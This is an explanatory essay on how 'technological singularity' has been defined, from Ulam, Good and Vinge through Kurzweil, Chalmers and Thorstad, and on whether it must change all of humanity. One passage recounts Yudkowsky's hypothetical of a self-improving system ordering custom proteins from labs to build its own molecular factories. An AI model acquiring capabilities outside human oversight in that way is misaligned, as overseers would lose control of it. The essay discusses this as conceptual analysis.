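# Must a technological singularity change all of humanity and the whole economy? How the term has been defined

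## What the word "singularity" has been used to mean

A technological singularity is a radical change in human affairs caused by technology, in most accounts by machines more intelligent than any person. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and novelists have all used the term, but with different meanings. Some mean the arrival of a single superior mind. Others mean a limit on what anyone can foresee, or a change in the whole economy or the human species. Under some of these definitions, but not others, it would be a singularity if machines far smarter than people appeared and most lives went on as before.

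People in the AI industry have lately made claims close to that case. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon", while granting that robots do not yet walk the streets and that people still die of disease. A year later he went further and said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. Elon Musk had posted the same claim three days before, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity in the "foothills" in May, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed with Altman, but TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) pointed out that the people in the dispute had no shared definition. By November the word was used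 loosely enough to head a magazine package on machine morals, brain implants and machine consciousness, and none of the six people whose views appear in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) defines it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an analogy that makes Altman's two statements compatible. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that someone who falls into a black hole crosses a point of no return, yet to that person "everything still seems the same as before". If the analogy is right, an ordinary working day is no evidence that the singularity has not come, but it is fairly good evidence if the word requires human life to have changed. The history of the term supports both readings.

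### From mathematics to "human affairs"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well behaved, often because its value grows without bound near that point. For example, the function 1/(T − t) exceeds every finite value as the time t approaches the date T, and it is undefined at T. This is called a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, has no such singularity because the quantity is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

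Physicists apply the word to the centre of a black hole. In their models, the whole mass is compressed into a vanishingly small volume, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains, and gravity near it approaches infinity, so the equations stop giving useful results. Stephen Hawking, in a passage that the Long Now Foundation reproduces, wrote that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down". The event horizon is the boundary around the centre from within which no light can escape. Writers on technology borrow from both ideas and often treat them as one, although the horizon only blocks an outside observer's view, while the known laws of physics fail at the singularity.

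*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that in 1904, before "singularity" was used in this sense, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" for technological change in general. The word was introduced in a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In that article, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

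That is nearly all Ulam reported of the conversation, and he paraphrased von Neumann rather than quoting him. The remark does not mention thinking machines. The sentence just before it reports von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop valuing abstract science because "the interests of humanity may change". The subject seems to be what humanity as a whole does and cares about.

The phrase "essential singularity" may contain a second idea. In mathematics, it means a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. On the next page Ulam used another term from the same branch of mathematics when he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. The extension can sometimes go around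 a singularity but never through one. Ulam did not connect the two phrases. If they belong together, the conversation was as much about the failure of forecasting as about the end of a way of life, and "singularity" had both meanings from the start.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mechanism that many people now associate with the word came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965 without using the word. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes Good's argument in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far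 behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In Good's argument, one machine is enough to start an intelligence explosion, and none of his premises concern jobs, households or countries. The intelligence explosion and the end of human affairs as we know them were separate ideas, from different people talking about different things. Popular accounts have since applied the later word "singularity" to Good's argument (Shivam credits him with describing "singularity" in 1965), which makes it easy to assume the two ideas were always one.

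Vernor Vinge said in an interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the piece that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

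Vinge made a larger claim in his 1993 essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after, a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. But he also described the event in terms of the failure of existing models, calling it "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The essay thus combines a new kind of mind, a failure of foresight and the end of an era. Vinge expected all three to arrive together, so he did not need to say which one the word meant.

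The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a general audience, with a different definition, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a future period, rather than a single moment, in which technology changes so fast and with such deep impact "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition depends on the pace of technology as a whole, not on any particular machine. Kurzweil wrote that the approaching event was already transforming every institution and aspect of life, "from sexuality to spirituality".

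If machines have become smart but human lives have not changed, Good's intelligence explosion could have happened in full, but Kurzweil's Singularity could not have, because it requires human life to be transformed. Usage today remains unsettled. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has a single entry that covers a radical transformation of society, the moment when artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence, and "the transition to posthumanity".

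### Three schools and nine meanings

In the best-known attempt to separate the word's meanings, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools. The Accelerating Change school (Kurzweil) holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. In the strong version, it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The Event Horizon school (Vinge) holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind and, in the strong version, absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school (Good, and Yudkowsky himself) holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop produces superintelligence, meaning minds vastly more powerful than human ones, before it reaches physical limits.

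Yudkowsky mainly argued that the moderate versions support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both other schools. The Event Horizon school denies that anyone can make such predictions, and the Intelligence Explosion school expects progress to outpace the old trend. He also called the Event Horizon the original meaning because, he said, Vinge coined the word. Ulam's sentence predates Vinge's first article by twenty-five years, so this is right only about the word's popular use.

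In 2010, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg made a finer division in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, which lists nine meanings he found in the literature and distinguishes them by what happens in each. The last column below adds what has to change before each definition is met.

| Meaning | What happens | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, with economic growth and social change linked to it | The economy |
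| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of newer technology | The economy, or the part of it that develops technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | A mind |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a smarter-than-human intelligence | A mind |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | An observer's foresight |
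| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation, such as posthumans or AI succeeding humanity | The species, or the way it is organised |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | The economy, or another system as interconnected |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | The economy |
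| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in finite time | Any one domain |

Some of these placements are debatable. The phase transition looks like the most sweeping of the nine, but Sandberg says that one version of it, in which people merge into a kind of super-organism, might include "parts or the whole of the human species". Self-improving technology could stay within one industry for a long time before it affected any national statistic. The two meanings that require only a mind are easier to place, because a single system in a single building would satisfy them.

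Sandberg then added that a singularity, in any of these senses, might be local, with one entity or small group taking off in capability, or global, with the whole economy evolving broadly. It might also be fast or slow, on timescales ranging from those of computers to those of history. He gave this one sentence before moving on to models of growth, so it is hardly an argument. But it shows that a careful surveyor of the field did not think worldwide scope was part of the word's meaning.

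Others have tried to recombine the meanings that Sandberg separated. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, proposed that every careful account of a singularity expected by the middle of this century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. This seems too strong unless "careful" is read narrowly. Ulam's sentence, which Eden treats as the canonical statement of discontinuity, doesn't mention superintelligence, and in the inflexion-point sense the singularity is the moment when acceleration stops. Eden's proposal also doesn't specify how many people a discontinuity has to affect.

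Newer definitions vary even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines the singularity as a state in which the global economy and civilisation no longer need human input. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause by acting as if the technological one were already under way or inevitable. On that account, society could go through an upheaval without superintelligence, the reverse of the case in which superintelligence arrives and nobody's life changes.

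### Whether anything becomes infinite

The word's mathematical origin has misled many readers into thinking that a technological singularity involves some quantity going to infinity, and so into dismissing it as physically absurd, as Sandberg complained. He included infinite progress in his list for completeness but remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. *The Economics of p(doom)* rules out infinite output in finite time as physically impossible but allows for a strong acceleration of growth. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats endless acceleration as "merely a conceptual idealization".

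Much earlier, in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson had collected critical comments on the singularity, and Vinge had replied that he did not claim "that the technological singularity implies that anything becomes infinite". He explained that he had taken the metaphor from general relativity to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He thought the label's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested infinity, and said he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, apart from its religious associations.

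Sandberg thought that a model with a finite-time singularity may fit growth accurately for a while, then stop applying because something it leaves out intervenes. The point where the model reaches infinity then indicates roughly when to expect a change of regime. It does not indicate how many people will experience that change.

### Three readings of "all of humanity"

Ulam's phrase "history of the race" might lead someone to insist that a real singularity has to affect all of humanity. "Affect all of humanity" can be read in three ways, and a change can fit one reading without fitting the others.

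In the strongest sense, a singularity changes all of humanity only if every person uses the new technology or is transformed by it, as with a brain implant that raised everyone's intelligence. A weaker sense requires only that everyone's life is altered, whoever holds the technology. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, for example, but people in other countries also live under the threat of them. In a third sense, the change is in a total, such as world output or world population. If automated factories in one country doubled world output while incomes and habits everywhere else stayed the same, that would count as a change in this sense, even though most people would notice little.

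Ulam's sentence fits the second reading best, since human affairs as we know them could end without every person taking part. Kurzweil's "human life will be irreversibly transformed" could fit either the first or the second. Definitions based on economic growth, including those that use Hanson's "growth modes" (long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate), belong to the third, because a growth rate describes the economy's total output.

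Sandberg's distinction between local and global does not match any of these readings exactly. He uses "local" to describe where the new capability is, and a capability in one laboratory could alter every life on Earth, double world output, or do neither. If machines far smarter than people appeared and most lives went on as before, the first two readings would, by assumption, not be satisfied. Whether the third was satisfied would depend on how much the machines produced.

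## Definitions that require only superhuman intelligence

Several of the best-known definitions of the singularity specify its cause, the arrival of an intelligence greater than any human's, but not how many lives it changes. They all draw in part on the argument Good published in 1965.

### Good's argument and its missing step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would by definition outdo any human designer. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow, though that is harder to establish. A machine that designs far better than the engineers who built it should be able to improve on their design and produce a better designer than itself, which could then do the same. But Good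 compared the machine with any one person, and a machine that outdoes each of a thousand engineers may not outdo all thousand working together. The gains might also shrink. If one generation gained ten points on some scale of intelligence, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the machines would improve forever without gaining twenty points in total.

Neither the argument nor its missing step concerns society. Good did have society in mind, since he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But that was his reason for wanting one, and a reader could reject it and still accept the whole argument.

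### Chalmers and Thorstad

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers presented Good's argument to academic philosophers and used "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". He expects human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than people (AI+) within decades after that, and, within further decades, AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse (AI++).

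Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ assumes that the gains in intelligence don't shrink with each generation. He relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in the intelligence of certain systems brings a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already set a minimum improvement for every generation, so McDermott would have to deny that machines could keep producing successors that much better than themselves. This answers the formal objection, but anyone who doubts that designing better minds will stay that easy can still reject the premise.

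Hanson objected instead that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores have been rising anyway and that cultural development also makes people more capable, so given enough time humanity would reach the same level without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. The word "rapid" in his definition therefore excludes slow improvement, even if everybody shares in it.

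Chalmers's argument considers society only as a possible obstacle. Each stage holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on. The argument does not mention jobs, output or the number of people affected. When Chalmers first came across the term in 1997, the idea that most attracted him was of history as a whole running towards one point, which he took to be an essential part of the singularity. He wrote in 2012 that he was a little disappointed to see the idea recede in later discussions, but his own definition leaves it out too.

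In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea but defines it much as Chalmers does. Under the hypothesis, self-improving AI agents would soon become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than an average person, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Riley Harris, in a summary of the paper, writes that this would take years or months at most. Thorstad compares machines with the average person and Chalmers compares them with the smartest, so a machine might meet Thorstad's definition first. Neither definition mentions society or the economy.

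Thorstad's evidence is also about machine intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. As Harris also reports, chipmakers kept up that pace only by spending vastly more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 on one leading estimate. These figures are evidence against rapid growth in machine intelligence, and they would be equally good evidence whether the machines remained isolated or ran the world economy.

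When a reader of Harris's summary brought up models of explosive economic growth, someone defending the paper replied that the paper was about the technological singularity, "not the economic singularity". Others rejected the distinction. One pointed out that economists generally consider innovation the main cause of long-term growth, and another preferred to reserve "singularity" for something like an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. The point about innovation is true, but innovation is still distinct from the growth it usually causes.

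Yudkowsky (2013) had already drawn this distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". His example of a speedup was Hanson's model of an economy in which software copies of scanned human brains do the work. Because firms could make more workers by buying more computers, the world economy might double within months. Hanson did not try to model any worker smarter than the smartest person alive, so his model describes an economic upheaval that does not require superintelligence.

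Yudkowsky described the intelligence explosion using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and the reaction grows only if k is above one. For minds, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible. With k below one, engineers might build a machine as clever as von Neumann and find that it was not worth the cost, while life continued mostly as before. With k slightly above one, AI would raise the world's growth rate gradually, as one contributor among many. With k far above one, a single system would improve itself very quickly. In Yudkowsky's example of this last case, the system emails DNA sequences to laboratories, gets custom proteins back and soon has its own molecular factories. The rest of the world would certainly notice, but a high k by itself concerns only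 the machine, and Yudkowsky warned that each of his scenarios adds many further assumptions.

### Vinge's criterion

Vinge's definition allows a broader range of causes. In his 1993 essay, he listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. On some of these routes, the superhuman beings would be people. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", reasoning that without it there would be a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed".

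Vinge cited the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age in which progress ends. Vinge imagined what such an age would be like if nobody ever automated design work. People would have very powerful hardware but could not improve it further, so performance would level off. He noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn the forecast.

Vinge's criterion excludes the general acceleration von Neumann described, at least as Vinge read him, because ordinary humans would still be doing the inventing. It also excludes nanotechnology on its own. In the 1998 exchange that Hanson organised, Bostrom argued that machines able to build almost anything from molecules would not bring a singularity without superintelligence, because complicated things would still be very hard to design. Vinge agreed, and predicted that the tools and design problems would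 become so complex that overall progress would level off. New technology could therefore change every household on Earth without amounting to a singularity in his sense.

But Vinge's reason for drawing the line there is a prediction that could be wrong. Hanson replied in 1998 that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any one of them, and he saw no reason for progress to stop at the limits of what one person can understand. If Hanson is right, people might absorb the riches, and Vinge's criterion would no longer separate the large changes from the small ones.

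Vinge also used the word "essence" inconsistently. Later in the 1993 essay he applied it to the "intellectual runaway", in which one intelligence creates a greater one, and so on. Superhuman intelligence could exist without a runaway, for example if a brain implant made one woman more intelligent than anyone in history and nothing further followed. Chalmers later treated the runaway as the defining feature, and wrote that greater-than-human intelligence by itself "falls short of a full singularity".

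### The two points of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. In his replies, Vinge reduced the concept to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

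The claim of plausibility is a forecast, so the only description of the singularity itself is that progress would become less understandable. (Whether it would be unknowable is a separate dispute.) Vinge gave no scale for this change. He added, when the discussion continued on a mailing list with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that the form of the post-human environment "is not at all specified or restricted".

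At this point Hanson gave up, writing that he had assumed Vinge had a specific concept that others could criticise, whereas Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson concluded that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen, and how fast the changes would come, were not part of the concept. He was right about that, but the concept doesn't require the changes to be "big" either, because progress can be hard to understand without making much difference to people who aren't involved in it.

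Bostrom had already seen why the concept was hard to define. He distinguished three claims in a passage quoted in Tim Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense*. Verticality is the claim that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that people create superhuman AI. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point nobody can predict anything, except maybe what follows directly from physics.

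Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and technology raced ahead, but the results were predictable, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. Vinge answered part of it by calling verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He kept unpredictability in a mild form, as the reduced intelligibility of his second point, with superintelligence as its cause. Someone could accept all three claims without any view on how many human lives would change.

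Some writers prefer not to use the word "singularity". Tyler recommends going back to Good's "intelligence explosion". In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom says the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people sometimes group together as "the singularity".

### A superintelligence that nobody notices

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, described a case that tests all these definitions well. He doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily want to run everything, or be able to, and noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Nielsen called an AI "dominant" if it seized control of every area in which people regard their own dominance as important. A "Limited AI" might instead occupy some niche that people hardly use. He compared this to the way people live with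 bacteria, since either could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. If a superintelligence did not compete with people for resources, it would have little incentive to dominate them, and parts of human life would go on much as before, with people still in charge.

Vinge did not insist that the singularity required a Dominant AI, though Nielsen thought that Vinge's version did. Vinge found it plausible that humans and superhumans could coexist in the same area, or that superintelligences might want to be somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that some lesser superhumans might still be stuck in human territory. He also thought that people might not recognise a superintelligence as intelligent and might take it for another force of nature.

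Suppose a machine improved itself within a few months until it was as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse, and then settled into a niche of this kind. This would fully meet Chalmers's and Thorstad's definitions. Good's intelligence explosion would also have happened, but people would still have to invent things for themselves, because a machine that ignored them would not share its designs. Vinge's superhumanity would exist without having ended the human era.

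If a singularity requires only superhuman intelligence, there is a good case for saying that one could happen unnoticed. Defining something by its cause lets us identify it even when the usual effects are missing. Doctors say that someone who carries the tuberculosis bacterium has an infection, even if that person goes decades without falling ill. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, which also began in one part of the world while most other species carried on as before. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that superintelligence might bring a singularity even without the technology to remake the physical world, especially if experience and thought are themselves among the important features of the world. On that view, a very large change could happen unobserved inside a machine.

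A definition that omits the effects, like Chalmers's, also has the practical advantage of leaving open whether a singularity would transform human life. If "singularity" meant such a transformation, the answer would be yes by definition.

Vinge's own reason for his criterion seems to count against calling the unnoticed machine a singularity. He made superhumanity essential because otherwise the technical riches would go unabsorbed. In Nielsen's case people do not absorb them either. Progress continues, but only among machines, and the people next door are no better off than in Stent's golden age, and probably worse off, since they don't get the riches. Vinge appears to have chosen superhuman intelligence as his criterion for the sake of the effects he was confident it would bring. When he listed the possible outcomes "for planning purposes" on the mailing list, he put an unrecognisable singularity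 in the same category as no singularity at all. His categories were a hard takeoff (a sudden rise to superintelligence), a soft takeoff (a gradual one) and a null case, in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)".

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, though the blogger liked much of his paper. It argues that Chalmers does not present his main theses in a way that shows clearly and simply why the singularity is a serious practical concern. If a definition covers only the growth of intelligence, the reasons for practical concern have to be given separately.

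Nielsen's case may also be harder to arrange than it looks. People and bacteria interfere with each other, as when people take antibiotics, and a machine that people built would start out running on computers and electricity that people already use. A singularity might more easily go unnoticed because there may be no particular day on which machines become smarter than people. Tyler points out that people vary widely in intelligence, and that machines already exceed them at some things while lagging far behind at others.

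These difficulties suggest that a superintelligence would probably affect people in some way, but the effect is not part of the definition. As Chalmers and Thorstad define the word, the unnoticed machine still counts as a singularity, so it doesn't follow from a singularity having happened that human life has changed. Harris writes that the singularity hypothesis implies that the world will be quickly transformed, but that conclusion needs a further premise. In 1998 the futurist Max More stated a strong version of this premise in order to reject it, namely that once greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Vinge replied that he did expect a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer, so sudden change can hardly have been part of what he meant by the word.

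## Definitions based on unpredictability, and unpredictable to whom

In 1998 Vinge reduced his concept to two claims, and the only effect of superhuman intelligence he kept was that progress would become harder to understand. Other writers define the singularity entirely as a failure of foresight. In Sandberg's wording of this definition, the prediction horizon, rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience". This meaning is still popular. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* explains the word as a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict how the technology will advance. Neither wording specifies how badly foresight has to fail, or whose foresight it is.

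### How strong the claim is

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) again complained that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate very far. They "felt an opaque wall across the future", and even an empire of a few planets now seemed to belong to the time after humans. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said that a prediction horizon was part of what he had meant by "singularity", but he described it more mildly there, as the failure of a simple model.

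A model can fail without the future becoming unknowable. The rule that a colony of bacteria doubles every hour works until the food runs low, but a biologist can then switch to a model that includes the food supply. The two printed versions of Vinge's essay differ on this point. The symposium text says that "our models must be discarded", whereas *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed version in the *Whole Earth Review*, says "our old models", which allows for new ones.

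People who call the future after a singularity unpredictable may mean that we do not know what it holds, that we cannot know, or that we would know less about it than earlier generations knew about their own futures. The first claim is true of almost any future, and more research might give us the missing knowledge.

The claim that we cannot know is far stronger. The usual argument for it, given by Yudkowsky (2007), is that to know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* generalises this: if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. But, as the same page notes, this rules out only complete prediction. Someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, just as a poor chess player can be sure of losing to Deep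 Blue without foreseeing its moves.

Nielsen, who had proposed the case of a superintelligence in a niche of its own, made a similar objection in 1998. He thought an event was partly predictable whenever people had reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others. For example, Bill Clinton's victory over Bob Dole in 1996 was very likely, though not certain, given what people knew beforehand. By this standard, the future after a singularity would be completely unpredictable only if every possible future looked equally likely. Physics already makes some futures look very unlikely, such as those with faster-than-light signals.

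Vinge's "mild form" is the claim that progress would be less knowable than in the past. He thought this "still very credible", and it probably is. But it is awkward as a definition because it sets no threshold for how much less knowable progress must become before a singularity has happened.

### Whose horizon it is

In the symposium version of his essay, Vinge wrote that the change will throw away all the previous rules "from the human point of view". The magazine version omits that phrase, but the claim is hard to assess without it. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators in 1998, wrote that every prediction involves an observer who estimates chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. An astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse centuries from now but may have no idea what her house will be worth in five years. A claim that the future is unpredictable is therefore incomplete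 unless it specifies to whom, in what respect and how far ahead.

Chislenko thought that nobody had an adequate model of how civilisation was developing and that most people had never tried to form one. He therefore concluded that the singularity had already arrived for most people. A future with more and smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry and suggests a position that the person approaching it never reaches.

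Michael Lorrey made that elusiveness his main point in the mailing-list discussion among Finney and colleagues. He took a singularity to be the limit of how far anyone can see into the future. He argued that as people approach this limit, technology also amplifies their intelligence, so they see further and the limit stays "ALWAYS in the future". Those who use the new technology may already have passed the limit of those who don't. Lorrey supposed that some people on Earth would find the internet culture of 1998 superhumanly incomprehensible, while its members would see them as savages. The novelist Damien Broderick replied sarcastically that this was undoubtedly why outsiders used such awestruck terms as "geek" and "nerd". He had a point, since people can be baffled by a technology without finding its users incomprehensible.

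A short blog note, *The event horizon is near*, compares this to falling into a black hole, where the horizon looks like a singularity to a fixed outside observer but someone falling in always sees it further down. Altman made a similar point in 2025 when he wrote that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The horizon at sea may be a better comparison, because Lorrey's horizon moves with the observer as a sailor's does, while all distant observers of a black hole agree on where its event horizon is.

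But it moves only for people whose understanding keeps pace. Damien Sullivan, who took part in both the commentaries and the mailing-list discussion, suggested imagining how progress looks to someone standing still. His example was isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society. Centuries of change reach them at once, with no chance to revise their ideas along the way, while nothing extraordinary has happened for the industrial visitors. Sullivan doubted that the same could happen to people at the leading edge, because they revise their picture of the world all the time. He could even imagine a singularity caused by bad schooling alone.

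### From the observer to reach

Sullivan's example leads to an argument that a singularity need not affect everyone. Under the prediction-horizon definition, a change is a singularity if it puts the future beyond what an observer can predict. Observers know different things, so the same change can be a singularity for some people and not for others. Groups with very unequal knowledge have met many times, so these partial singularities have been common.

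The weak point in Sandberg's wording is the ambiguous word "our". If it means all human beings without artificial enhancement, including the best informed, the hunter-gatherers did not live through a singularity, because other people understood what was happening to them. This reading makes singularities rare, and there may never have been one. It seems closer to what Vinge had in mind, since he was writing about minds beyond any human's.

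But this reading involves all of humanity only as observers. Everyone could be unable to predict or understand something that altered hardly anyone's life, such as what Nielsen's superintelligence does in its niche. Sullivan described a change that is enormous for those who undergo it but barely registers in the economy. If people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", he wrote, a science-fiction writer could no longer imagine stories about them, "even while an economist was observing nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". So singularities need not change most lives under either reading, although the claim that they are common depends on each observer having a separate horizon.

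### Vinge's case against "horizon"

Vinge partly agreed. In his last post to the discussion, he granted that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and he saw one advantage in "horizon", that it implies ongoing change. He still preferred "singularity". People had coped with past technological horizons because the human mind is flexible, but he expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

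His other reason was that "horizon" suggests a traveller who remains the same person throughout. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. Vinge thought this difference too large for the word "horizon", even though the child contains whatever the embryo was and could be called an enhanced version of it. He was also thinking of computer systems made of many processes that merge and split. If some of those processes were at least as powerful as a human mind, it would be hard to say which was the original person, or to describe the result as "us" moving on to better things.

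Vinge's reply weakens Lorrey's picture, which depends on one observer who keeps advancing while the horizon stays ahead. If the being at the end is not the person who set out, no single observer has made the journey. The embryo is a poor example, though, because an embryo has no view of the future to lose. The reply also applies only to people whom the technology transforms. Anyone else remains the same person, with the same horizon as before. If the definition includes loss of identity, the change must be very deep in whoever undergoes it, but it could affect one person or all of humanity.

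### The goldfish

Hanson argued against the claim that we could not understand posthumans. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought this assumed that no creature can understand another that is much more intelligent. He thought the important division was between minds that can handle abstract ideas in general and minds that cannot. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have language, logic and sciences of the mind, so even if the best account of some new mind required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He expected our ability to foresee the future to decline gradually the further ahead we look, as it always has,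 with no sharp cutoff.

Hal Finney argued that a more modest kind of prediction is possible without understanding. Insects may understand nothing, he wrote, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, and that model copes with humans to some extent. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. This is only partly reassuring, because a butterfly's instincts don't warn it that someone plans to build on its meadow.

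Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but he said he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind, and would make decisions using vast amounts of information processed unconsciously. Vinge found it fairly easy to imagine such a creature, which would be "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'". This is a large concession if unknowability defines the singularity, but a much smaller one under the mild form of the claim.

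Bostrom objected that some outcomes stay predictable even if superintelligence arrives and technology advances rapidly. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, we should be able to predict some of their behavior using economic reasoning. Since people would build the first superintelligence, it would probably share its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. Anyone who knew those values would know roughly what kind of world to expect, though perhaps not what living there would feel like.

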